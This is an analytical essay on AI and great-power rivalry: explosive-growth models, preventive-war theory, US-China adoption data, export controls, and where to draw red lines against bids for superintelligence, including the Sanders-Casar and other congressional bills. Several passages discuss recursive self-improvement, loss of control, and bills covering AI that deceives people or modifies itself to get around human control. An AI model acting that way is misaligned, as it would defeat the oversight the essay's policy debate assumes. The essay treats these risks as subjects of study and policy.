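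Estimates of how much faster the whole economy would grow differ widely. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from 2021, finds it plausible that the world economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century, which it calls explosive growth. It puts growth in output per person in the most advanced economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900. RAND used a growth model covering 2025 to 2045 to estimate that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. Most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

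Small differences in growth add up. If two economies start out equal, and one grows at rate g while the other grows at rate h, the first will be ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ times as large after t years. With h fixed at 3 percent, this gives:

| Leader's annual growth | Size relative to rival after 10 years | After 20 years | Leader's share of combined output after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 50.9% |
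| 10% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 51.6% |
| 30% | 10 | 105 | 55.8% |

The 6.8 percent row adds RAND's estimate to ordinary growth of 3 percent. If the leader grew at 10 percent a year, its economy would be 3.7 times the size of its rival's after 20 years, which is a large advantage but would leave the rival time to respond. At 30 percent, the leader's economy would be ten times the size of its rival's after a decade.

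The table assumes that the rival never speeds up, so the ratio between the two economies keeps rising. If the rival adopts the same technology a few years later, the ratio levels off. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another. The time between them stays the same while the distance grows. A rival five years behind an economy growing at 3 percent is 14 percent smaller. If the leader grows at 30 percent, the same delay leaves the rival 73 percent smaller, which makes the leader's economy 3.7 times as large. The ratio then stays at 3.7 for as long as the delay stays at five years. How far the leader pulls ahead therefore depends largely on whether it can stop the rival from copying the technology.

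### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, in which growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. In the simplest version, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from size Y₀, it reaches

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k sets the pace. Say one country starts out 25 percent larger than another and grows at 3 percent a year to begin with, while the smaller one grows at 2.4 percent. After 20 years, the larger economy is 1.6 times the size of the smaller one. After 30 years it is 3.5 times as large, and after 33 years it is 26 times as large. (Shortly afterwards the formula gives an infinite output, so a real economy would have to slow down before then.) For most of that time the rivalry would look quite ordinary, and then one side would pull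 away within about three years.

Forethought finds several problems with this story. Countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if everyone else traded together they could outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much, and the United States might reach it alone. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar change could give the United States about 70 percent.

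No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every year, the leading country might accept that loss to gain permanent dominance, or threaten a break to get better terms.

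The strongest obstacle is copying. DeepSeek built on techniques from American companies, and a country that exports robots can't stop its customers from taking them apart. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would make money by having its AI teach workers in German factories to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It suggests this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

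*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends export controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but the same licences and inspections, applied to China, could help keep it permanently poorer. Beijing might reasonably consider that a greater threat than a laboratory's uncertain attempt to build superintelligence.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how an early lead could become permanent. In the model, two economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies or invests. But the gaps also widen one another, because better AI gets wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware. If this feedback is strong enough, even a modest lead grows until the follower can't catch up.

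Such a lead doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, an AI worker is no more productive than a human one, and each of the leader's advantages would fade at about 20 percent a year without the feedback. The gap still widens over 20 years because the leader learns so much about improving AI by using it. A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it ends up protecting the leader's position if the leader puts enough of its income into hardware.

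Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, in which some leads faded and others became overwhelming. The simulations can't establish which outcome is more likely, because there is no historical evidence on how strong the main feedbacks would be, and Sytsma had to test a range from no effect to a very strong one. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it.

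Sytsma finds that a follower gains the most by intervening while the gap is still small. Intervention could simply mean investing more, but the same reasoning applies to sabotage, which is a problem for anyone who wants states to tolerate economic competition. If Chinese leaders believed they were falling behind in such a feedback loop, they would have little reason to wait for an intelligence recursion before acting.

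*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. A country with the best AI could still fall short of economic dominance because it would need chips, electricity, factories that can use what the AI designs, and foreign customers, and many of these would be outside its control. It could therefore gain a lead in AI research quickly but take much longer to gain an economic lead.

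### Which advantages could make an attack worthwhile?

In Powell's model, for a strike that would destroy 5 percent of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning had to jump by a little over five percentage points in one period. Applying this threshold to the growth table means treating a period as a year and assuming, very crudely, that each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. Growth of 10 percent against 3 percent then raises the faster-growing country's chance by 1.6 points in the first year, which is far too little. Growth of 30 percent against 3 percent raises it by 5.8 points, which is just enough. Neither increase is close to the 25 points needed for a strike that would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake.

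Nuclear weapons make even the faster case less dangerous than this suggests, for the reasons Fearon gave. But an economy that depends on AI may be easier to attack than older ones were. Britain couldn't have stopped Germany's rise before 1914 by destroying a few buildings. If a country's growth depended on a small number of huge datacentres and chip factories, its rivals could set it back with much less effort and loss, and Powell's model makes that kind of attack the most likely.

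Drone fleets and ordinary economic growth don't meet the conditions for preventive war, at least between nuclear powers. They take years to build up, and the other side can see them coming and respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* reasonably tolerates both.

A system that could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would give the rival a reason to attack if it arrived faster than the rival could add decoys or quieter submarines. This would be true whether a superintelligence or a team of naval engineers designed the system. But attacking a nuclear power would be enormously risky, so the rival would probably try to protect its weapons first. A much better AI hacker could shift the balance of power just as suddenly. Other countries might not know about it, though, so a war over it would be more likely to start from a wrong guess than from a considered decision to attack.

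Explosive growth is the hardest case to judge. It could meet the conditions if the leader kept its technology from spreading, because the follower would expect to fall further behind every year with no prospect of catching up. If the technology spreads, the follower can expect to share in the growth a few years later and has much less reason to fight. Whether the leading country sells its AI abroad therefore matters a great deal for peace, and *Superintelligence Strategy* has no red line for that.

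## Could falling behind in AI adoption push a state to gamble on superintelligence?

A country that is losing the economic and military competition could try to overtake the winner by building a superintelligence first, rather than by attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a race to superintelligence would make officials this reckless, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But they also expect AI adoption to be "a determining factor in national strength", and a government that agreed could feel it was losing if it fell behind in adoption, even without a race to superintelligence.

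If so, two parts of their strategy work against each other. The better one country does in the competition the strategy encourages, the less its rival has to lose by bidding for superintelligence.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that pioneers a major technology is often not the one that gains the most power from it. His theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and need many further inventions to go with them. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when engineers redesigned factories around many small motors, which took decades.

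Ding therefore expects the country that spreads the technology most widely (diffusion) to gain the advantage, and he thinks a large supply of ordinary engineers helps more than a few brilliant laboratories. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but Ding argues that the United States rose further because it spread machine tools across many industries.

Armed forces have a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. He gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain had the best battleship fleet in the world, and its navy at first wanted carriers for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The Japanese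 and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed war at sea. Britain had the money to do the same, but it is hard to persuade a navy to change when it believes it is already winning. Horowitz worries that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

A country can therefore have excellent AI models and still lose ground. Both theories also suggest that it would lose ground slowly.

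### Are the two countries running different races?

One popular view is that the United States wants to reach superintelligence first, while China wants AI in every factory and clinic. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) similarly describes America as competing in sprints and China in a marathon.

Chinese policy gives the idea some support. The "AI Plus" plan, published by China's State Council in August 2025, aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr interprets most reports on Chinese thinking as showing that experts there expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But the plan lists scientific research first among its areas, and the White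 House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) also includes measures to speed up adoption.

The adoption figures don't show China ahead. Over 700 million people in China, more than half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Six months earlier, the figure was 602 million, or 42.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). In the United States, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026. The Chinese rate seems to include children and pensioners, since 602 million is 42.8 percent of about 1.4 billion, China's whole population, so the real gap is probably smaller than it looks.

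Surveys of a single country can differ by more than this. Microsoft put AI use in the United States at 33.0 percent of working-age people in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st in the world, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That is just over half of Harvard's figure for nearly the same group.

Figures for firms are no easier to compare. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By early October the share was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Bureau's data. Among firms with at least 250 employees it averaged 40.7 percent over the six latest surveys, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence*,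 calculated. (An executive order has since made the Bureau write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in its questions, so official American usage now applies the word to customer-service chatbots.)

*上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers' adoption of AI in key uses reached 34.2 percent in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 points. Only 10.6 percent of the larger manufacturers used large AI models, the kind behind modern chatbots. The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) cites a much higher estimate for industry, 47.5 percent, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier. The definitions are too loose for anyone to say with confidence which country's firms are ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, an argument he discussed with The Wire China.

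AI adoption has had little economic effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study completed mostly in June, also found only a small effect on national productivity. Generative AI saves American workers an estimated 2.1 percent of their hours, according to Harvard's tracker. Even if Chinese workers saved none, the American advantage would be worth only about 2 percent of output, which would give Beijing little reason to despair. AI agents that can do a day's work unaided may change this quickly, but the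 figures for mid-2026 don't yet show it.

China is also in the race. Its AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026), and it opened its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips with all the main parts made in China. Elon Musk's xAI had installed that many Nvidia chips at one site in 2024, so China is behind in hardware, but it is building the kind of facility needed for frontier training. Some leading Chinese companies also say they want to build artificial general intelligence.

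US policy on chip exports to China has both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to approved Chinese customers. By July 2026 a digital rights report by Human Rights in China, HRIC (2026), described tightening export controls and reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek was designing its own chip. The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

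So the two governments differ in emphasis, but both countries are running both races. Neither has clearly fallen behind in adoption.

### When would a bid be worth the risk?

Suppose that a state must choose between accepting its place in the tolerated competition and bidding for superintelligence. Let s be the chance that a bid would succeed if nobody interfered, q the chance that rivals would sabotage it, and v the value to the state of accepting the status quo. If victory is worth 1 and failure 0, the state bids when

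s(1 − q) > v

With s = 0.5 and q = 0.4, a bid is worth 0.30. A state that values the status quo at 0.45 holds back. A state that faces the same odds and the same threat but is doing worse, and so values the status quo at only 0.25, bids. To deter it, its rivals would have to raise the chance of sabotage above 0.5.

More generally, deterrence requires the chance of sabotage, q, to be greater than 1 − v/s. For the state at 0.45, a chance just above 10 percent is enough, but for a state at 0.10 it has to exceed 80 percent, which would be hard for any intelligence service to achieve. A country that wins too much of the tolerated competition could therefore weaken its own deterrent even if its ability to sabotage stays the same.

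Winning might strengthen the deterrent in another way, because a country that is better at using AI may have better hackers. In this example, though, those hackers would have to raise q from 0.4 to more than 0.5 just to make up for the fall in v.

In the model, failure is no worse than total defeat. A government that took the risk of losing control of AI seriously would rate failure lower, because losing control could kill everyone, including its own citizens. If failure is worth −0.2, the same bid is worth 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.16, so even the state at 0.25 holds back. The slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite attitude, that defeat is as bad as death. Persuading leaders that they couldn't control a superintelligence may therefore do as much to prevent a bid as threatening to sabotage it.

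A state that falls behind may also become less able to make a bid for superintelligence. Slower growth leaves it less money for chips, and researchers may leave for richer countries. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while v falls from 0.45 to 0.25, a bid is worth 0.18, which is less than v, so the state still holds back. Falling behind can push a state to bid only if v falls faster than s.

This makes Rapley's picture of two races more worrying than it sounds. If the United States had the best models while China pulled far ahead in factories and armies, the United States would have a high s and a falling v, the combination most likely to lead to a bid for superintelligence. It would see superintelligence as its last chance to use its better laboratories before China's industry became overwhelming.

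### How declining powers have behaved

The political scientist Dale Copeland reached a similar conclusion about war. *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the states that start major wars are usually strong militarily but expect a deep and unavoidable decline. Rising states can wait, and a state that has already declined a long way is less likely to win, so the temptation to attack is greatest while a declining state is still strong. A state bidding for superintelligence would be trying to outrun its rival rather than attack it, but it would accept a terrible risk for much the same reason.

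In 1941, Japan gambled on war with the United States despite poor odds. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America and had perhaps two years' worth in reserve. According to Scott Sagan's *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944.

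Japan's leaders hoped early victories would persuade the United States to settle, since few of them thought Japan could win a long war. Tojo Hideki, then the army minister, reportedly told the prime minister that sometimes a man has to jump from the terrace of Kiyomizu temple with his eyes closed. Japan opened the war with its aircraft carriers, which it had learned to use much better than the country that invented them.

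In the model's terms, s was low, but Japan's leaders thought v was even lower and falling every month as they used up their oil. Copeland's later book, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), emphasises such expectations. A state that depends on trade may remain peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue, and become dangerous when it expects to lose it. However, the embargo was only part of the reason Japan's leaders valued peace so little. They could probably have regained access to oil by withdrawing from China, but they considered that unacceptable after years of fighting there. Another government with the same oil reserves might have chosen differently.

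Leaders may also gamble when their country has no reason to. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke modelled a leader whose citizens can't see what the leader knows, and so remove leaders who lose wars. This discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who would be removed after even a small defeat may risk a catastrophic one by fighting on in the hope of a lucky victory.

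The same could happen with AI. A president who had promised to beat China, or a Chinese leadership that had staked its authority on national revival, might privately value an honourable second place at 0.05, even if it was worth 0.45 to the country. At the earlier odds, that leader would bid for superintelligence.

Still, most declining powers don't gamble. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) examined 18 cases of great powers in sharp relative decline since 1870 and found that the declining power cut back its commitments in at least 11, and perhaps as many as 15. The Soviet Union did so in the late 1980s, when it was far behind the West in computing. Its nuclear weapons probably helped, as Fearon's argument would suggest. The same protection would keep v above some minimum for China or the United States, if they trusted their weapons to survive a first strike.

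### Copying or sabotage instead

The easiest way for a state to recover from a slow start is usually to copy the leading state. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects moving first to bring a limited advantage in most areas because AI is a general-purpose technology. Companies develop most AI for commercial customers, so it tends to spread, and a lagging state can buy it, download it or hire people who know how it works. If a lagging state's leaders expect to catch up, v includes the better future they expect as well as their present difficulties.

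According to Horowitz's earlier article, however, copying would be harder if the most important military uses came from secret defence research instead of commercial products, or if the computing power needed became too expensive for all but the richest countries. Copying also does little for an organisation that refuses to change, as happened in Britain with the aircraft carrier, whose design it already had.

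A laggard that can't catch up may prefer sabotage to a bid for superintelligence. Damaging a datacentre is much easier than building a superintelligence, and it carries no risk of losing control of one. As with the followers in Sytsma's model, a falling v therefore threatens the bargain even if no laggard ever tries to build a superintelligence.

Russia is the clearest example of a state with more reason to sabotage a superintelligence project than to attempt its own. Horowitz quotes Vladimir Putin as saying of AI in 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." But Russia has far fewer chips, less money and a smaller AI industry than the US or China. If it had a 2 percent chance of building superintelligence first, it would hold back unless it valued the status quo less than 2 percent as much as building it first. A country with thousands of nuclear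 warheads should value the status quo far more than that.

Russia could use its skilled hackers and spies to steal a leading model or disrupt the project that made it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI-enabled attacks may be harder to trace, which adds to the risk of escalation between great powers. If an American datacentre failed during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might blame China for a Russian attack. A bargain between the United States and China would not by itself remove that danger.

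### What export controls do to the odds

American controls on advanced chips make it harder for China to train a frontier model, which lowers s, its chance of succeeding in a bid for superintelligence. They also make it harder for Chinese firms to run AI in factories and offices, which lowers v, the value of the status quo to China.

Suppose that China starts with s = 0.5 and v = 0.45, and that controls reduce s to 0.3. With the chance of sabotage still at 0.4, a bid is now worth 0.18. If the controls do only moderate harm to the economy and v falls to 0.35, China has even less reason to bid than before. But if they do so much harm that v falls to 0.15, China bids, although its chance of success is much lower than it was. (These figures are invented, and nothing suggests that China is anywhere near the second case.)

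Controls also lose some of their effect as China makes more of its own chips. Its all-domestic cluster and DeepSeek's reported chip project are steps in that direction. If domestic production restored the chip supply for a few national laboratories before it did so for ordinary firms, s would recover before v, which would be the worst order for anyone hoping to prevent a bid.

Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, partly because falling behind could lead to "desperate actions". The same reasoning applies to China. An American government that wanted to deter a Chinese bid for superintelligence would have some interest in Chinese firms doing reasonably well from AI, and in Beijing expecting that to continue.

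In principle, Washington could sell China enough chips to run AI throughout its economy but not enough to train a frontier model. An ordinary business mostly needs chips for inference, meaning running a finished model, and DeepSeek's planned chip is for inference. But an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI, would also need large amounts of inference, so selling China many inference chips would not be safe either.

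## What would count as a bid for superintelligence?

A government that threatens to sabotage superintelligence projects has to decide which projects count, and its rivals have to be able to tell. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a datacentre that only runs AI services for consumers. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code at a site and report whether anyone there was creating "new destabilizing models", without revealing trade secrets. But the inspectors would first need a definition of a destabilizing model.

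### A government project and a company's model

The clearest case of a bid for superintelligence is the Manhattan Project for AI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its November 2024 annual report. The Commission urged Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the government sending chips to a desert compound under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets Washington put its own orders ahead of other customers', with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly.

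The Commission itself recommends signing multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies and giving AI supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. It doesn't mention a compound. Without the announcement, much of this would look like a government buying a lot of computing power from companies that were building datacentres anyway.

A company's general-purpose model is much harder to classify. It might answer customers' emails, write software for a bank and help the company's researchers design its successor. The company could be the first to reach superintelligence even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

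### Six places to draw the line

| Line | What it would catch | What it would miss | Ordinary work it would include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an intelligence recursion | Large numbers of AIs designing their successors without people | Research in which people still do a small share of the work | Perhaps some automated tuning of commercial models |
| Reaching a capability threshold | A model with a dangerous skill, whoever built it | A project that hasn't succeeded yet | General-purpose models that are good at programming or chemistry |
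| Using more than a set amount of training compute | Very large training runs | Efficient methods, many smaller runs, research done by finished models | Most leading commercial models |
| Hiding or hardening a project | A secret or buried datacentre | A project that a company runs in the open | Protection against thieves and spies |
| Declaring an aim of dominance | The Commission's programme | Anyone who keeps quiet | Companies and politicians who boast |
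| Directly threatening nuclear deterrence | A system for finding missile submarines, with or without superintelligence | Loss of control, subnuclear dominance | Some satellite imaging and ocean research |

Even the Commission's programme would certainly cross only one of these lines, the declared aim, on the day Congress funded it. It would not yet have a new model, recursion or a way to find submarines. A state that waited for one of those before responding would have to let the clearest possible bid go ahead for months or years.

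Hendrycks and colleagues put most weight on recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research. The trouble is the word "fully". Suppose that AI works 100 times as fast as people and takes over a fraction f of the research, measured by how long people would have needed for it. If the steps have to happen one after another, research speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/100)

Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 91 percent gives the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, but it wouldn't be a recursion under their definition, because people would still be doing 9 percent of the work. A company could keep a few human scientists in the process and truthfully say that it had never started a recursion. The speed-ups would probably be smaller in practice, because research also has to wait for experiments to run.

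Compute is easier to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a large cluster can now reach that total in days. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of 100,000, the size xAI had in 2024, would need about three days. If China's domestic chips were only a tenth as fast, its new cluster of the same size would need about a month. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covers nearly every frontier developer, including companies that only want to sell a better AI assistant for office work.

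Raising the threshold for training compute would spare more companies. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. A developer could also train 20 models just below the threshold and have them work together. And a threshold for training compute doesn't count the inference that recursive self-improvement would need.

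Secrecy is better evidence of intent than of capability. When the United States, Britain and France revealed in 2009 that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, Barack Obama said its size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) similarly argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state has amply confirmed its belligerent intentions if it fortifies its AI project and refuses to negotiate, even after its rivals have begun to retaliate.

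A buried datacentre would be a fairly strong sign of a bid for superintelligence, because few companies would pay for one just to protect a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival can infer less from other kinds of protection. A company that follows their advice to guard its model weights against terrorists also becomes harder for China to spy on. Their advice to build far from cities has a similar drawback, since a new datacentre in the desert could look a lot like the compound they warn about.

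A declared aim has the opposite problem, since declaring one takes almost no effort. In September 2026, the week Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI, since "artificial" suggests to him that the technology isn't real. Trump has therefore declared something very like an aim of dominance, but in language that could refer to any AI product. China would be foolish to treat the speech as proof of a secret project, but it should take the same words seriously if they appear in a law with a budget attached.

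Drawing the line at AI that threatens nuclear deterrence comes closest to what rivals fear most, and it would leave nearly all commercial work alone. It would also cover a submarine-tracking system that didn't need superintelligence, which is an advantage because such a system could be very dangerous. But it would not cover a company that loses control of its AI. The line also comes late, because by the time a superintelligence had begun working on how to find submarines, its owner might be able to defend it.

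### What American bills would prohibit

Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because they think it too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations, and the definitions in two congressional bills support their view. S. 2604, a Senate bill from July 2025 about AI and national defence, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses almost the same words for superintelligence, describing it as AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. One bill could therefore have the Pentagon prepare for the same AI that the other would criminalize.

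Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, which set a somewhat higher threshold. It defined superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is still much lower than the "vastly better" that Hendrycks and colleagues require. An AI slightly better than people at 60 percent of tasks and very bad at the rest would qualify under the bill.

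Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is narrower. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes it as covering systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. A system would need all of these traits, so a model that exceeded human cognition but couldn't modify itself would fall outside the definition. The bill would set up a testing programme instead of a ban, partly to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

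The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and any one of them would trigger the ban, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside their own company. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

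Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason seems to be right about the text, although the sponsors may have meant something milder. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. According to the September summary, a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced models, and only superintelligence would be destroyed.

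However, removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would be very difficult, because that research consists largely of programming and running experiments. A model that is good at writing software for a bank will usually be good at writing it for an AI laboratory too. Banning that ability would therefore be close to banning good programming models, which are among the industry's most useful commercial products. The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" AI until the department had set its rules. Stan reports that the bill defines "advanced" by the same 10²⁵ operations as the European law. Gary Marcus, an AI scientist who often criticises the industry, is open to a temporary pause, but he wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the proposal goes too far.

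In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract some Republicans. This is much closer to the line Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. Reason found that that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna also announced the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

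Anthropic's recent progress shows why the definition matters. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, this is AI-assisted research, which states should tolerate. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a model that helps double the pace of progress might well "greatly accelerate" AI research, in which case possessing it would be illegal. A skinny bill could allow or prohibit such a model, depending on a definition that Casar has not yet offered.

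The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a limit fits Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war better than any fixed threshold because it targets sudden shifts. It would also apply equally to recursive self-improvement and to a laboratory where people still did 9 percent of the work.

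But somebody would have to choose a measure of capability. A model might gain only a few points on general tests yet become much better at hacking, or gain many points by learning things of no military interest. Limits on American companies alone would also not slow Chinese ones.

None of these proposals is law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer.

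### Does the line have to be precise?

Critics of MAIM have argued that deterrence can't work without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has one, because sabotage would clearly be justified against a huge fleet of AIs that was building the next generation by itself. David Abecassis, one of the critics, objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if those are wrong, states with inspectors in each other's datacentres could agree on an earlier line. (Whether a rival would notice in time is a separate problem.)

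More importantly, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that no rival wants to find out exactly where the line is.

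This is reasonable evidence that a vague threat can prevent something extreme, though rivals may also have had little to gain from causing a blackout in peacetime. The threat has worked less well against milder acts. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Similarly, a vague threat might deter Congress from funding the Commission's programme but not stop companies from automating a little more of their research each year.

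A more basic difference is that a country can stay far from the line on cyberattacks while giving up almost nothing, because no ordinary business involves blacking out another country's cities. To stay equally far from a vague line on AI research, it would have to give up work that makes a lot of money and that its rivals may be continuing. The vaguer the line, the more of that work is at risk, and the more tempting it is to assume that the other side isn't serious about the line.

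Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the law is full of deliberately vague terms, such as "reasonable", which still affect how people behave. They say tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and that it is particularly fragile. But American tax law uses them too. A business can deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including a "reasonable" allowance for salaries. Still, people do look for ways around precise rules, and a limit of 10²⁵ operations would give companies a reason to stop just short of it.

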